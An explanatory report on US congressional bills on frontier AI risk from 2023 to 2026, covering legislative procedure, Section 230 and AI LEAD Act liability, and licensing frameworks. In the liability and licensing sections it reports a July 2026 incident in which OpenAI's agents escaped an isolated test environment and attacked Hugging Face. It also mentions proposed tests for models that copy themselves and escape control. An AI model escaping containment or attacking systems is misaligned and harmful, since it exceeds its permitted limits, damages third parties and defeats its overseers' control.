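# Federal bills on frontier AI risk that never reached a floor vote in Congress, 2023 to 2026

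## How a bill reaches a vote in Congress, and which bills are at issue

Since 2023, members of both parties in the US Congress have proposed laws on the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Some would make developers test their systems for dangerous behavior, some would require developers to get a government license, and others would let injured people sue. Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives (435 members) and the Senate (100), and both must pass a bill in identical words before it can go to the president. As of 4 December 2026, neither chamber had held a floor vote, meaning a vote of its full membership, on any of these proposals. The lame-duck session, the period between the November election and the start of the new Congress, was still under way on that date.

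Each two-year term of Congress has a number. The 118th Congress began in January 2023, the 119th began in January 2025, and the 120th begins in January 2027. A bill that Congress has not enacted by the end of a term lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it to try again.

These bills concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Which models qualify keeps changing, which is awkward to write into a statute, so drafters usually pick a stand-in: the amount of computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue, or what the model can do. Computation and revenue are easy to check, but a model below the threshold may still be dangerous. A definition based on capability addresses the danger directly, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it.

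Drafters have relied on three tools. *Evaluation* means testing a model for dangerous behavior. Government scientists might, for example, check whether a model will guide a user through making a nerve agent. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make such testing mandatory. *Licensing* means a company needs permission to build or release a model, much as a drug maker needs approval before it sells a drug. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, outlined a licensing scheme in 2023, and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 applied the idea to a narrower set of dangers. *Liability* means the developer pays for harm. If a chatbot coaches a teenager toward suicide, for example, the parents can sue the company. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023 and the AI LEAD Act of 2025 both rely on liability.

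Several other bills combine these tools or use milder versions of them. They include a 2023 bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, the FRONTIER Act in the House, and a Senate effort in September 2026.

### From introduction to the calendar

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), written by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the usual route of a bill, which many bills do not follow. Only a member can introduce a bill. In the House, the Speaker then refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, and each committee may work only on its own part. In the Senate, a bill normally goes to the single committee whose subject predominates. AI touches commerce, courts, energy and national security, so the way a sponsor drafts a bill helps decide which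 committee chair will control it.

That chair has the most influence at this stage, because committees receive far more bills than they can work on and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks the few that get attention. The committee may hold a hearing, at which invited witnesses make short statements, submit longer written ones and answer questions. A hearing publicizes a proposal, but a bill can advance without one.

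The key step in committee is the markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The chair chooses the text, which can be the bill as introduced or a new draft, and the meeting ends when a majority votes to report the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect that majority, so a bill without enough support usually gets no markup, and few bills are voted down in committee. On the day of the vote, the committee has only "ordered" the bill reported. It reports the bill when it files it with the chamber, which can take some time.

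A reported bill goes on the chamber's calendar, which makes it eligible for floor consideration but does not guarantee it. For the last session of the 118th Congress, the Congressional Record's *Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) reports 500 measures still pending on the Senate's calendar and 285 on the House's.

### Getting a vote on the floor

In the Senate, the majority leader usually decides which bills to bring up, and brings one up by moving that the chamber proceed to it. Senators can debate that motion without limit, and if they agree to it, they can debate the bill without limit too. No Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on legislation, so opponents can filibuster by threatening to keep talking or otherwise delay until the leader gives up.

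The Senate can end a filibuster through cloture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, sixteen senators sign a motion to end debate, the Senate normally votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and it succeeds with three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. The Senate can then consider the bill for up to 30 more hours before voting on it, and a simple majority is enough to pass it. Senators can filibuster most bills twice, first on the motion to proceed and then on the bill itself. A few opponents who insist on every step can therefore make even a bill with 70 supporters take up much of a week. The Senate met on 178 days in 2023 and 176 in 2024, and the majority leader also has to fit spending bills, nominations and other business into those days.

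House leaders have more power than Senate leaders to bring a bill to a vote. Majority party leaders schedule most bills under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. A bill that can win a majority but not two-thirds goes through the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four. The committee writes a special rule that determines how long debate lasts and which amendments members may offer. The House votes on the rule, then on the bill, and each needs only a simple majority.

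When leaders in both chambers want a vote, the earlier stages hardly delay it. No committee reported the 2023 bill that raised the federal debt ceiling. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) lists its introduction on 29 May, House passage on 31 May, Senate passage on 1 June and the president's signature on 3 June.

### Ways round a committee

The Senate's quickest way to pass a bill is by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up and pass the bill, and if nobody objects, it passes without a recorded vote. Hawley's bill to declassify intelligence on the origin of COVID-19 passed the Senate this way on 1 March 2023, the day it was introduced, and became law on 20 March. He tried the same method in December 2023 for his and Blumenthal's AI liability bill, but another senator objected.

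An objection blocks a request for unanimous consent without a vote. The bill stays where it was, and its sponsor can ask again the next day. The public learns only where the senator who asked and the one who objected stood. The objector may dislike the bill, want changes to it, or think a committee should deal with it first. A blocked request is therefore neither a floor vote nor a defeat, although sponsors and journalists sometimes say the Senate "rejected" the bill. Many objections never become public, because a senator tells the leader privately that he or she would object, and the leader does not ask. Senators call this a hold.

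A chamber can also discharge a committee from a bill, which removes the bill from the committee's control. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) records a typical Senate case from 3 December 2024, when the Senate discharged its Agriculture Committee from a bill on salinity control in the Colorado River basin and then passed the bill. This kind of discharge works for bills that face little opposition. In the House, 218 members, a majority, can also sign a discharge petition to force a vote that their leaders do not want. Because the signatures are public, majority-party members who sign are openly defying their leaders. In a limited number of cases, a Senate sponsor uses a series of procedural steps to bypass committee and put a bill directly on the calendar.

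The last workaround is to attach a proposal to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense authorization act or a measure to keep the government funded. In most circumstances, a senator may offer an amendment unrelated to the bill under debate, but after cloture, amendments must be germane. The House generally requires germane amendments from the start, unless the special rule waives the requirement.

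A proposal attached to a larger bill depends on the deal behind that bill. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) describes a stopgap spending bill of nearly 1,550 pages from December 2024 that included provisions on health care, American investment in China and the site of the RFK football stadium in Washington. Congress then passed a much shorter package. Some of the dropped proposals passed on their own, and others did not. The stadium proposal passed, and National Archives' *118th Congress*, a list of that Congress's laws, shows it as the last one, Public Law 118-274, approved on 6 January 2025.

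### How many bills get this far

Most bills on any subject never leave committee. These totals for the 118th Congress combine the two yearly tables in the Congressional Record. Each row counts only bills that began in that chamber and what that chamber did with them.

| 118th Congress (2023–2025) | Bills introduced | Committees reported | Chamber passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 5,646 | 547 (9.7%) | 275 (4.9%) |
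| House | 10,556 | 831 (7.9%) | 660 (6.3%) |
| Both | 16,202 | 1,378 (8.5%) | 935 (5.8%) |

The gap between the last two columns is much larger for the Senate. The House passed about four of its own bills for every five that its committees reported, while the Senate passed about one for every two. These ratios are rough because some bills pass without a committee report, but they fit what the rules would suggest. House committee chairs usually work with the leaders who schedule floor votes, whereas a Senate bill approved by a committee still needs either 60 votes or no objection from any senator.

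Passage is the closest measure of a floor vote in these tables, but it is inexact. It includes bills that the Senate passed by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, and excludes bills that reached the floor and failed.

The 118th Congress enacted 274 public laws, about 1.7% of the 16,554 bills and joint resolutions introduced. Joint resolutions are counted because they can also become law, and at least five of the 274 began that way. A bill's chances were also poor in earlier Congresses. Brookings (2024) puts the ratio of bills passed to bills introduced in the Senate at 0.090 for the 117th Congress (2021–2022), the lowest of the six Congresses from 2011 to 2022. Part of the fall came from an increase in the number of measures senators introduced, from 3,767 in the first of those Congresses to 5,428 in the last.

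Figures for the 119th Congress are provisional, but its completion rate appears lower than the 118th's. *US Congress Legislature*, from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, shows 16,767 measures introduced and 101 completed (0.6%) in an undated snapshot, compared with 19,315 and 275 (1.4%) for the 118th. Both counts include resolutions as well as bills. TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, used data from the tracking site GovTrack for the first fourteen and a half months of the term and found 79 enactments. That pace would produce about 130 by the end of the term, the lowest total since at least 1973–74.

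The pace of lawmaking early in a term is misleading, though, because Congress enacts more of its laws late, as GovTrack points out. The 118th Congress enacted 34 laws in its first session and 240 in its second. Many stalled proposals get their last chance in the final weeks of a term, so the status of any bill in December 2026 needs a fresh check.

### Who ran Congress from 2023 to 2026

In the 118th Congress, Democrats held the Senate, Republicans held the House, and Joe Biden was president. Republicans then won the White House and both chambers for the 119th, with a Senate majority of 53 to 47. Neither party had the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster in either Congress, so an AI bill supported by only one party could not have survived one. In 2025, a bill backed by every Republican senator would still have needed seven Democrats.

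Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was Senate majority leader in 2023 and 2024, led the most prominent attempt at a bipartisan AI law in these years. He started with nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" in 2023, where technology executives and other guests briefed senators, rather than with bills. In May 2024 he and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published a "roadmap" for AI policy that made recommendations but left committees to draft the laws.

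In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy say they think holding the forums behind closed doors was a serious mistake. They object that the Senate released no comprehensive public record of the forums, and that the resulting document emphasized new funding and included little about guardrails. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg answer that the secrecy was partly to blame, since neither the press nor the public could see why Congress needed to act.

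They are not neutral, since they wrote to Schumer in June 2023 to object to the format, and it is hard to know how much weight to give their claim. No rule required public hearings before a bill could advance, and committees held public hearings on AI that year, including a House hearing in March 2023 at which Hickok testified. Their complaint is stronger when it concerns time, because the forums and the roadmap took up roughly a year of a two-year Congress. Committees then had about seven months to turn recommendations into law, a period that included a presidential election.

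Control of Congress changed again in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers (Miller, *Balance of power latest*, 2026). According to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026), a net gain of four seats gives them at least 51 senators, nine short of the 60 needed for cloture. Hickok and Rotenberg cite NBC News exit polls in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centers, and 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their own community, so the 56% may reflect opposition to local construction more than fear of frontier models. Sponsors who want their bills considered after the 119th Congress will have to reintroduce them in January, and Democratic chairs will then decide which ones get a markup.

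## Liability: the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act and the AI LEAD Act

A liability law lets a developer build and release what it likes, and courts decide afterwards whether the developer must pay for any harm. Hawley helped introduce both of the main liability bills. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which he introduced with Blumenthal in 2023, would have taken a legal defense away from AI companies. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced with him in 2025, would give injured people a new federal right to sue.

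### What Section 230 shields

Section 230, added to the Communications Act of 1934 in 1996, protects online services from lawsuits over what other people post on them. If someone posts a false accusation on a forum, the person accused can sue the author but generally cannot sue the forum. The forum is still responsible for anything it writes itself. Subsection (c)(2)(A) also protects services that act in good faith to remove material they consider objectionable. These protections cover small websites and individual users as well as large companies. Much of their value comes from allowing a judge to dismiss a suit at the start, before the defendant has spent heavily on lawyers.

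Section 230 immunity depends on whether the information came from somebody else. Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing content counts as a source of it and gets no immunity for it. This test is harder to apply to generated text than to a forum post. A company whose chatbot repeats a restaurant review word for word looks like a forum, but if the chatbot composes a new accusation, the company looks more like an author, because it chose the training data and built the system that picked the words. The company could argue that the model learned from text other people wrote, and that the user's prompt asked for the result. Many real chatbot answers fall between these cases, such as a summary that combines ten web pages and adds an error. According to GigaLaw's *Bill Would Not Allow Section 230 Protections for Content Created by AI*, legal experts and lawmakers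 have questioned whether works created by AI would qualify for immunity.

### S. 1993

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, S. 1993, on 14 June 2023. A month earlier, they had held a Senate hearing on AI where all three witnesses, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, agreed that Congress needed to act, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*.

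*S. 1993* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would make two short amendments to Section 230. One would define generative AI as a system that can produce novel text, video, images, audio and other media from prompts or other data. The other would stop Section 230 from limiting any civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the conduct at issue "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. Section 230's protection for removing objectionable material would stay.

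S. 1993 would not have created a new ground for a lawsuit. Senator Josh Hawley's office claimed that it would empower people harmed by generative AI to sue, but they would still have needed a claim under another law, such as defamation or negligence. The bill would only have stopped the company from using Section 230 as a defense. It is also uncertain how much this would have changed, because descriptions of the bill disagree about whether AI companies have immunity. Its official title describes it as a bill to "waive immunity", which assumes that they do. *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from Hawley's office, says it "would clarify" that they do not. If they do not, the bill would have done little more than save plaintiffs an argument at the start of each case.

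The word "involves" caused more trouble. Suppose a reader uses a grammar tool built into a newspaper's comment section to polish a defamatory comment. The reader wrote the accusation, but a suit against the newspaper would arguably involve its provision of generative AI, so the newspaper could lose its immunity. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made this objection in *Sen. Hawley fast tracks bill to strip generative AI of Section 230*, which lists autocorrect, grammar apps and photo touch-up tools among the products at risk. A narrower bill that removed immunity only for content generated by the service's own system would still have covered the chatbot cases that worried Hawley.

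Hawley and Blumenthal led the Judiciary subcommittee that handles technology, but S. 1993 went to the Commerce Committee, as bills that amend the Communications Act normally do. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was that committee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party.

### Hawley's request and Cruz's objection

The Commerce Committee had not marked up the bill by December 2023, so Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent. Opponents heard about the plan in advance, and on 11 December TechFreedom, a technology policy group, organized a letter to Schumer and to Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists signers who rarely agree, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative free-market group. In the letter, which the R Street Institute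 (2023) published, they argued that the bill was "overly broad" and did not target any clear problem.

Hawley made his request on 13 December, and Cruz objected (Washington Examiner, *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz*, 2023). The fullest account of their exchange is the transcript in Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*. Techdirt is a technology site that strongly defends Section 230, and its commentary is hostile to both men.

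Hawley argued that technology companies were the only ones in America that nobody could take to court. He described a Microsoft chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife, and another chatbot that had asked a user, who did kill himself, why he had not done so sooner. He also said that 58% of young people had used generative AI in the past year, and almost 30% had used it to deal with anxiety or mental health problems. He wanted parents to be able to sue technology companies just as they can sue a company that puts asbestos in baby powder. He said his bill contained no regulation or new standards and only removed a protection that other industries lack.

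Cruz objected that the Commerce Committee had not considered, marked up or heard testimony on the bill, although the committee had reported 22 bills that year. He contrasted the bill with the 2017 one that removed some Section 230 protection from sites profiting from sex trafficking, which gained 70 Senate cosponsors and went through committee before passing with two votes against. He also said that investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI startups that year, over 14 times the amount invested in Chinese ones, and that he did not want to endanger that lead. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but he wanted to take immunity away only from companies that censor speech.

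Hawley then reminded Cruz that he had once recommended letting people take technology companies to court, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz replied that he still favored liability if it was "focused" and "targeted", but that "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on every AI company was not prudent.

Cruz was right that the bill had skipped committee, but as a member of the minority he could not schedule a markup, so his offer to work on it together did not guarantee one. Hawley's two examples supported his case less than they appeared to, because in both the chatbot had produced the offending words itself, and Section 230 is least likely to cover such output. The family in the suicide case would find it harder to prove that the chatbot caused the death than to overcome Section 230, and S. 1993 would not have helped them prove it.

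The objection blocked Hawley's request, and the bill lapsed with the 118th Congress in January 2025. An objection also stopped an AI bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in September 2026. Senators sometimes use requests like Hawley's mainly to make a point. On the day of Hawley's request, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Rand Paul of Kentucky asked for the third time to end a COVID vaccine requirement for the Senate's teenage pages, and Chris Murphy of Connecticut objected for the third time.

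### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley introduced S. 2937 on 29 September 2025. In U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), every AI system is a product, and the developer is liable if a claimant proves any one of four things by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system, and this caused the harm.
- The developer did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm.
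- The developer made a specific promise about the system, the system did not live up to it, and this caused the harm.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was sold or distributed, and the defect caused the harm.

The last is strict liability, under which the developer must pay even if it "exercised all possible care" and even if the injured person never bought anything from it. The danger counts if it arises from use or misuse of the system that the developer could reasonably foresee.

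The AI LEAD Act defines a system's "design" to include the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" the system develops, so a developer cannot defend itself simply by saying it never meant the model to learn something. Harm includes physical, financial and reputational injury and emotional distress. The bill also gives users under 18 more protection by presuming that a risk is not obvious to them.

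Other provisions favor the developer. A claimant who alleges a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The text attaches this requirement to the claim for careless design but describes it in the language of strict liability, so a court would have to decide whether it applies to both kinds of claim.

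Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that uses someone else's model, which the bill calls a deployer, would be liable in its own right only if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. Neither developers nor deployers could use their terms of service to make customers waive their rights under the bill.

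The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court. They would have four years from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For minors, that period would not start until they turned 18.

The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. In *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the law firm Leake & Andersson counts about 100 state AI measures enacted in 2025 and interprets the bill as a minimum standard that state laws can exceed. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before its enactment if the suit was filed afterwards. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks this could raise due process and fairness concerns, because a company could owe damages under a standard that did not exist when it acted.

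The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, on which both sponsors sit. Earlier that September, parents had testified at a congressional hearing about their children's use of chatbots (The Washington Times, 2025). The bill's findings cite teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them. The bill has made no visible progress since its referral, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill-tracking page, still listed it as introduced at the end of August 2026.

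In April 2026, the committee unanimously approved Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors (Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The GUARD Act applies to one type of product and mostly to one group of users, whereas the AI LEAD Act would expose every developer of almost any AI system to lawsuits. That difference probably helps explain why the committee advanced the narrower bill but not the broader one, though its members have not had to give a reason.

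### A company hit by a cyberattack

The bills' sponsors talked mostly about teenagers and chatbots, but the bills would also apply to the harms people fear from frontier models. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to find a flaw in a payroll firm's software and write the code to exploit it. The firm loses $3 million to downtime and repairs. The criminal is abroad and will never pay, so the firm sues the model's developer.

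Under ordinary state law, the obvious claim is negligence. The payroll firm must establish that the developer owed it a duty of care and was careless, that the carelessness caused the loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. The details vary by state, but each of these is difficult to establish. Courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for a stranger's crime unless the crime was foreseeable, and the developer will argue that the criminal could have used a different tool. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the firm suffered no injuries or property damage. A product liability claim would not require proof of carelessness, but courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

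S. 1993 would leave all those steps in place. The developer might argue that Section 230 protects it because the exploit was the criminal's content, produced by the criminal's prompts. The bill would block that defense, but the payroll firm would still have to prove the rest of its case. If a court would have rejected the defense anyway, the bill would not help the firm.

The AI LEAD Act would help the payroll firm much more, but the firm might not be able to sue under it. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and the heading of its main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". But the section granting the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A judge who read that list strictly would dismiss the firm's case, and a state attorney general who sued instead could seek compensation only "on behalf of individuals".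 The sponsors could fix this by changing a few words in markup.

If the judge let the firm sue, financial loss would count as harm, and the firm would not need to show a special duty. The firm could argue that the developer failed to add a safeguard that a competitor used, such as a filter that refuses to write working exploits, or that the model was unreasonably dangerous because hackers would predictably misuse it. The firm would still have to prove causation. The developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, which could matter if a criminal stripped the safeguards out of a downloadable model. But that exception covers only changes the developer did not authorize or reasonably anticipate, and developers know that people remove safeguards.

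A real case from 2026 tests the bill differently. In July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that the attackers were its own agents, which had escaped a test environment meant to be isolated, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack.

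A company in Hugging Face's position could make an ordinary negligence claim more easily, because it would not have to account for an independent criminal's role in the harm. Section 230 would hardly matter, because there is no outside user whose content the developer could claim to be hosting. The AI LEAD Act would fit this case worse than the payroll firm's. Its strict liability rule depends on whether the system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and a developer may not have sold or distributed a model that it is still testing. The company could still claim careless design, since "design" includes testing, but the rule on alternative designs also depends on the time of sale. Durbin and Hawley wrote the bill for products that reach customers, but a frontier model can cause harm before it is released to them.

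### Cost, causation and speech

Opponents worry that lawsuits would put small developers out of business. The AI LEAD Act has no threshold for revenue, computing power or number of users, and its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover a two-person company selling a scheduling tool. A large developer can pay for years of litigation, but a small one might close before it could prove that it did nothing wrong. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar argument about the earlier No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*.

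Durbin responds in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, that the threat of lawsuits will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". The bill protects some small firms, because a court must generally dismiss a business that only licenses a model if the developer is in the case and can pay. But that rule also gives the business a reason to license from a large developer, since it could be held liable in place of a startup that goes bankrupt. A size threshold would answer most of this objection, but it would also exempt a small company whose chatbot harmed a child, even though teenagers' deaths are the only example of harm in the bill's findings.

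A second dispute concerns causation. Techdirt argues that nobody can know whether a chatbot pushed a particular person to suicide, and that blaming one is a huge leap. This is a good reason for some plaintiffs to lose but a weaker reason to prevent them from suing, because the AI LEAD Act requires claimants to prove causation, and courts already weigh disputed causes in cases about drugs and medical errors. The bill does ease the burden in one respect, by letting a court infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from defects. Courts have long experience of what ordinarily happens with exploding bottles but very little with chatbots, so early judgments could vary widely.

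The last objection is that a chatbot's words are speech, and the law should not treat them as a defective product. Techdirt rejects Hawley's comparison with asbestos on these grounds. The Transparency Coalition, in a statement on the Senate Judiciary Committee's site, replies that product liability law has covered everything "from car brakes to aspirin" and should cover AI too. Durbin and Hawley assert in the bill's findings that it works "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress cannot settle that First Amendment question through a finding.

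The objection is stronger when a suit concerns the opinions a chatbot expressed, because the court would come close to judging speech. It is weaker when the suit concerns how the company built the product, such as a missing age check or the lack of any response when a user mentions suicide. It is weaker still in the payroll firm's case, which concerns code that broke into a computer.

### Newer proposals, and a bill to limit liability

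Two newer liability proposals had also not reached a floor vote by 4 December 2026. Hawley and Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, is a separate bill that he introduced on the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the CLAIM Act as a draft in 2026. A draft gets a bill number and a committee only when a member introduces it.

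Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed reducing developers' liability instead. Her RISE Act of 2025 would limit it when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish information about how the systems work. Lummis belonged to the Senate majority, and her bill did not face the same industry opposition as Hawley's bills because it offered AI companies something they might welcome. If it also lapses without a vote when the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027, the lack of votes on Hawley's bills will be weaker evidence that senators sided with the industry against them, because a bill that favored developers will have failed in the same way.

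## Licensing: the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Blumenthal and Hawley were also interested in licensing, which can prevent harm instead of compensating for it. On 16 May 2023, they held the first major congressional hearing on the idea.

### The hearing of May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows how far the three witnesses agreed. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each of them for two or three specific rules. Altman began by proposing a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted independent audits and a set of tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control.

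Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license a reactor before anyone can build it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry, preferred the example of the Food and Drug Administration. A developer would have to make the case that a model's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside scientists would check that case. A drug company can develop a drug before it needs approval to sell it, so Marcus's comparison puts the government's decision later than Graham's. Altman suggested licensing for both development and release.

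Christina Montgomery of IBM thought the government should regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, rather than the technology itself. She did not think a new agency was necessary, although she allowed that some tools might need a license. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, answered that the same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud. Her point is even stronger for weapons, because regulators can require a bank to follow lending rules when it uses AI to judge loan applications, but a terrorist does not disclose what he is using a chatbot for.

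Hawley was also skeptical of an agency. He said that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they are supposed to watch, and suggested letting people sue instead. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, was more worried that regulators without enough money and scientists would be no match for the companies' own experts.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman how a law should define the systems that need a license. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold for training computation, or compute, and adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. His examples were a model that could manipulate people's beliefs and one that could help create new biological agents.

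### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of the year. The whole text, which is available in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), fits on a page and makes five recommendations:

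- Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants.
- People could sue AI companies over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms, and Congress would clarify that Section 230 does not protect AI.
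- The government would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries.
- Developers would disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system.
- Companies using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer a human review, and there would be strict limits on generative AI involving children.

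The framework includes both the agency that Altman wanted and the lawsuits that Hawley had suggested as an alternative. Its strong conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff respond to Hawley's complaint about capture. But it does not define a "sophisticated" model, or specify whether a company would need the license before training a model or only before releasing it. Its two categories also differ greatly in size, since only a few companies could build something like GPT-4 in 2023, while even a small firm selling facial recognition to shops would need a license.

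The licensing regime apparently never became a bill, although CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted news reports that the framework would form the basis of one. Instead, the senators took up parts of the framework separately. They introduced a bill on personal data and copyright in 2025, and a press release about it from Senator Josh Hawley's office still called the 2023 text a "bipartisan framework", which suggests that the text had not become a bill. The framework's liability recommendation overlaps with the AI LEAD Act, and its testing requirement resembles the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, under which developers would submit their systems to an Energy Department testing program.

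### The Romney group's framework

A second group of senators started with the worst dangers and then considered which models might cause them. On 16 April 2024, Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine) wrote to Schumer and the three colleagues working with him on the AI roadmap. In their letter (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024), they accepted that AI may spread disinformation, bias and fraud, but their proposal covered only the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons.

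The senators cited warnings from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and scientists at the national laboratories. They conceded that a determined person, particularly one with expertise, could already find much of the dangerous information online. They worried that a single tool could collect it and explain it to people without expertise. This claim is narrower than saying that AI reveals secrets, and it is easier to test, because researchers can compare how far novices get with and without a model.

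Their framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) that were either general-purpose or intended for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. It would place controls at three stages:

- Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would vet their customers and report big purchases.
- Developers would notify the government before a training run, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and protect the model from theft.
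- Before release, the government would evaluate the model and issue a license that set how widely the developer could share it. It might let anyone download a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

The senators left open who would run the scheme. They suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of several agencies like the one that reviews foreign investments in American companies.

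The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction, praised the framework as one of the first in Congress to address extreme risks directly. But MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) objected that the framework dealt only with misuse. A system that its developers cannot control might cause a catastrophe even if everyone using it meant well. This objection looks stronger after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which no criminal directed.

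Schumer's group did not take up the proposal. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), the group's roadmap largely avoided the subject. Romney told Roll Call that the United States had still taken no regulatory action to restrict activities that could lead to existential or other serious harm.

### What S. 5616 would have required

On 19 December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill based on their framework. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, would apply to a model that met all of these conditions:

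- Its training used more than 10²⁶ operations.
- It was general-purpose, or its designers meant it to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.
- People in the United States could use it.

The bill added radiological weapons, such as dirty bombs, to the framework's four dangers. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department within 180 days, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The bill would have authorized $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, which would have helped it compete for engineers.

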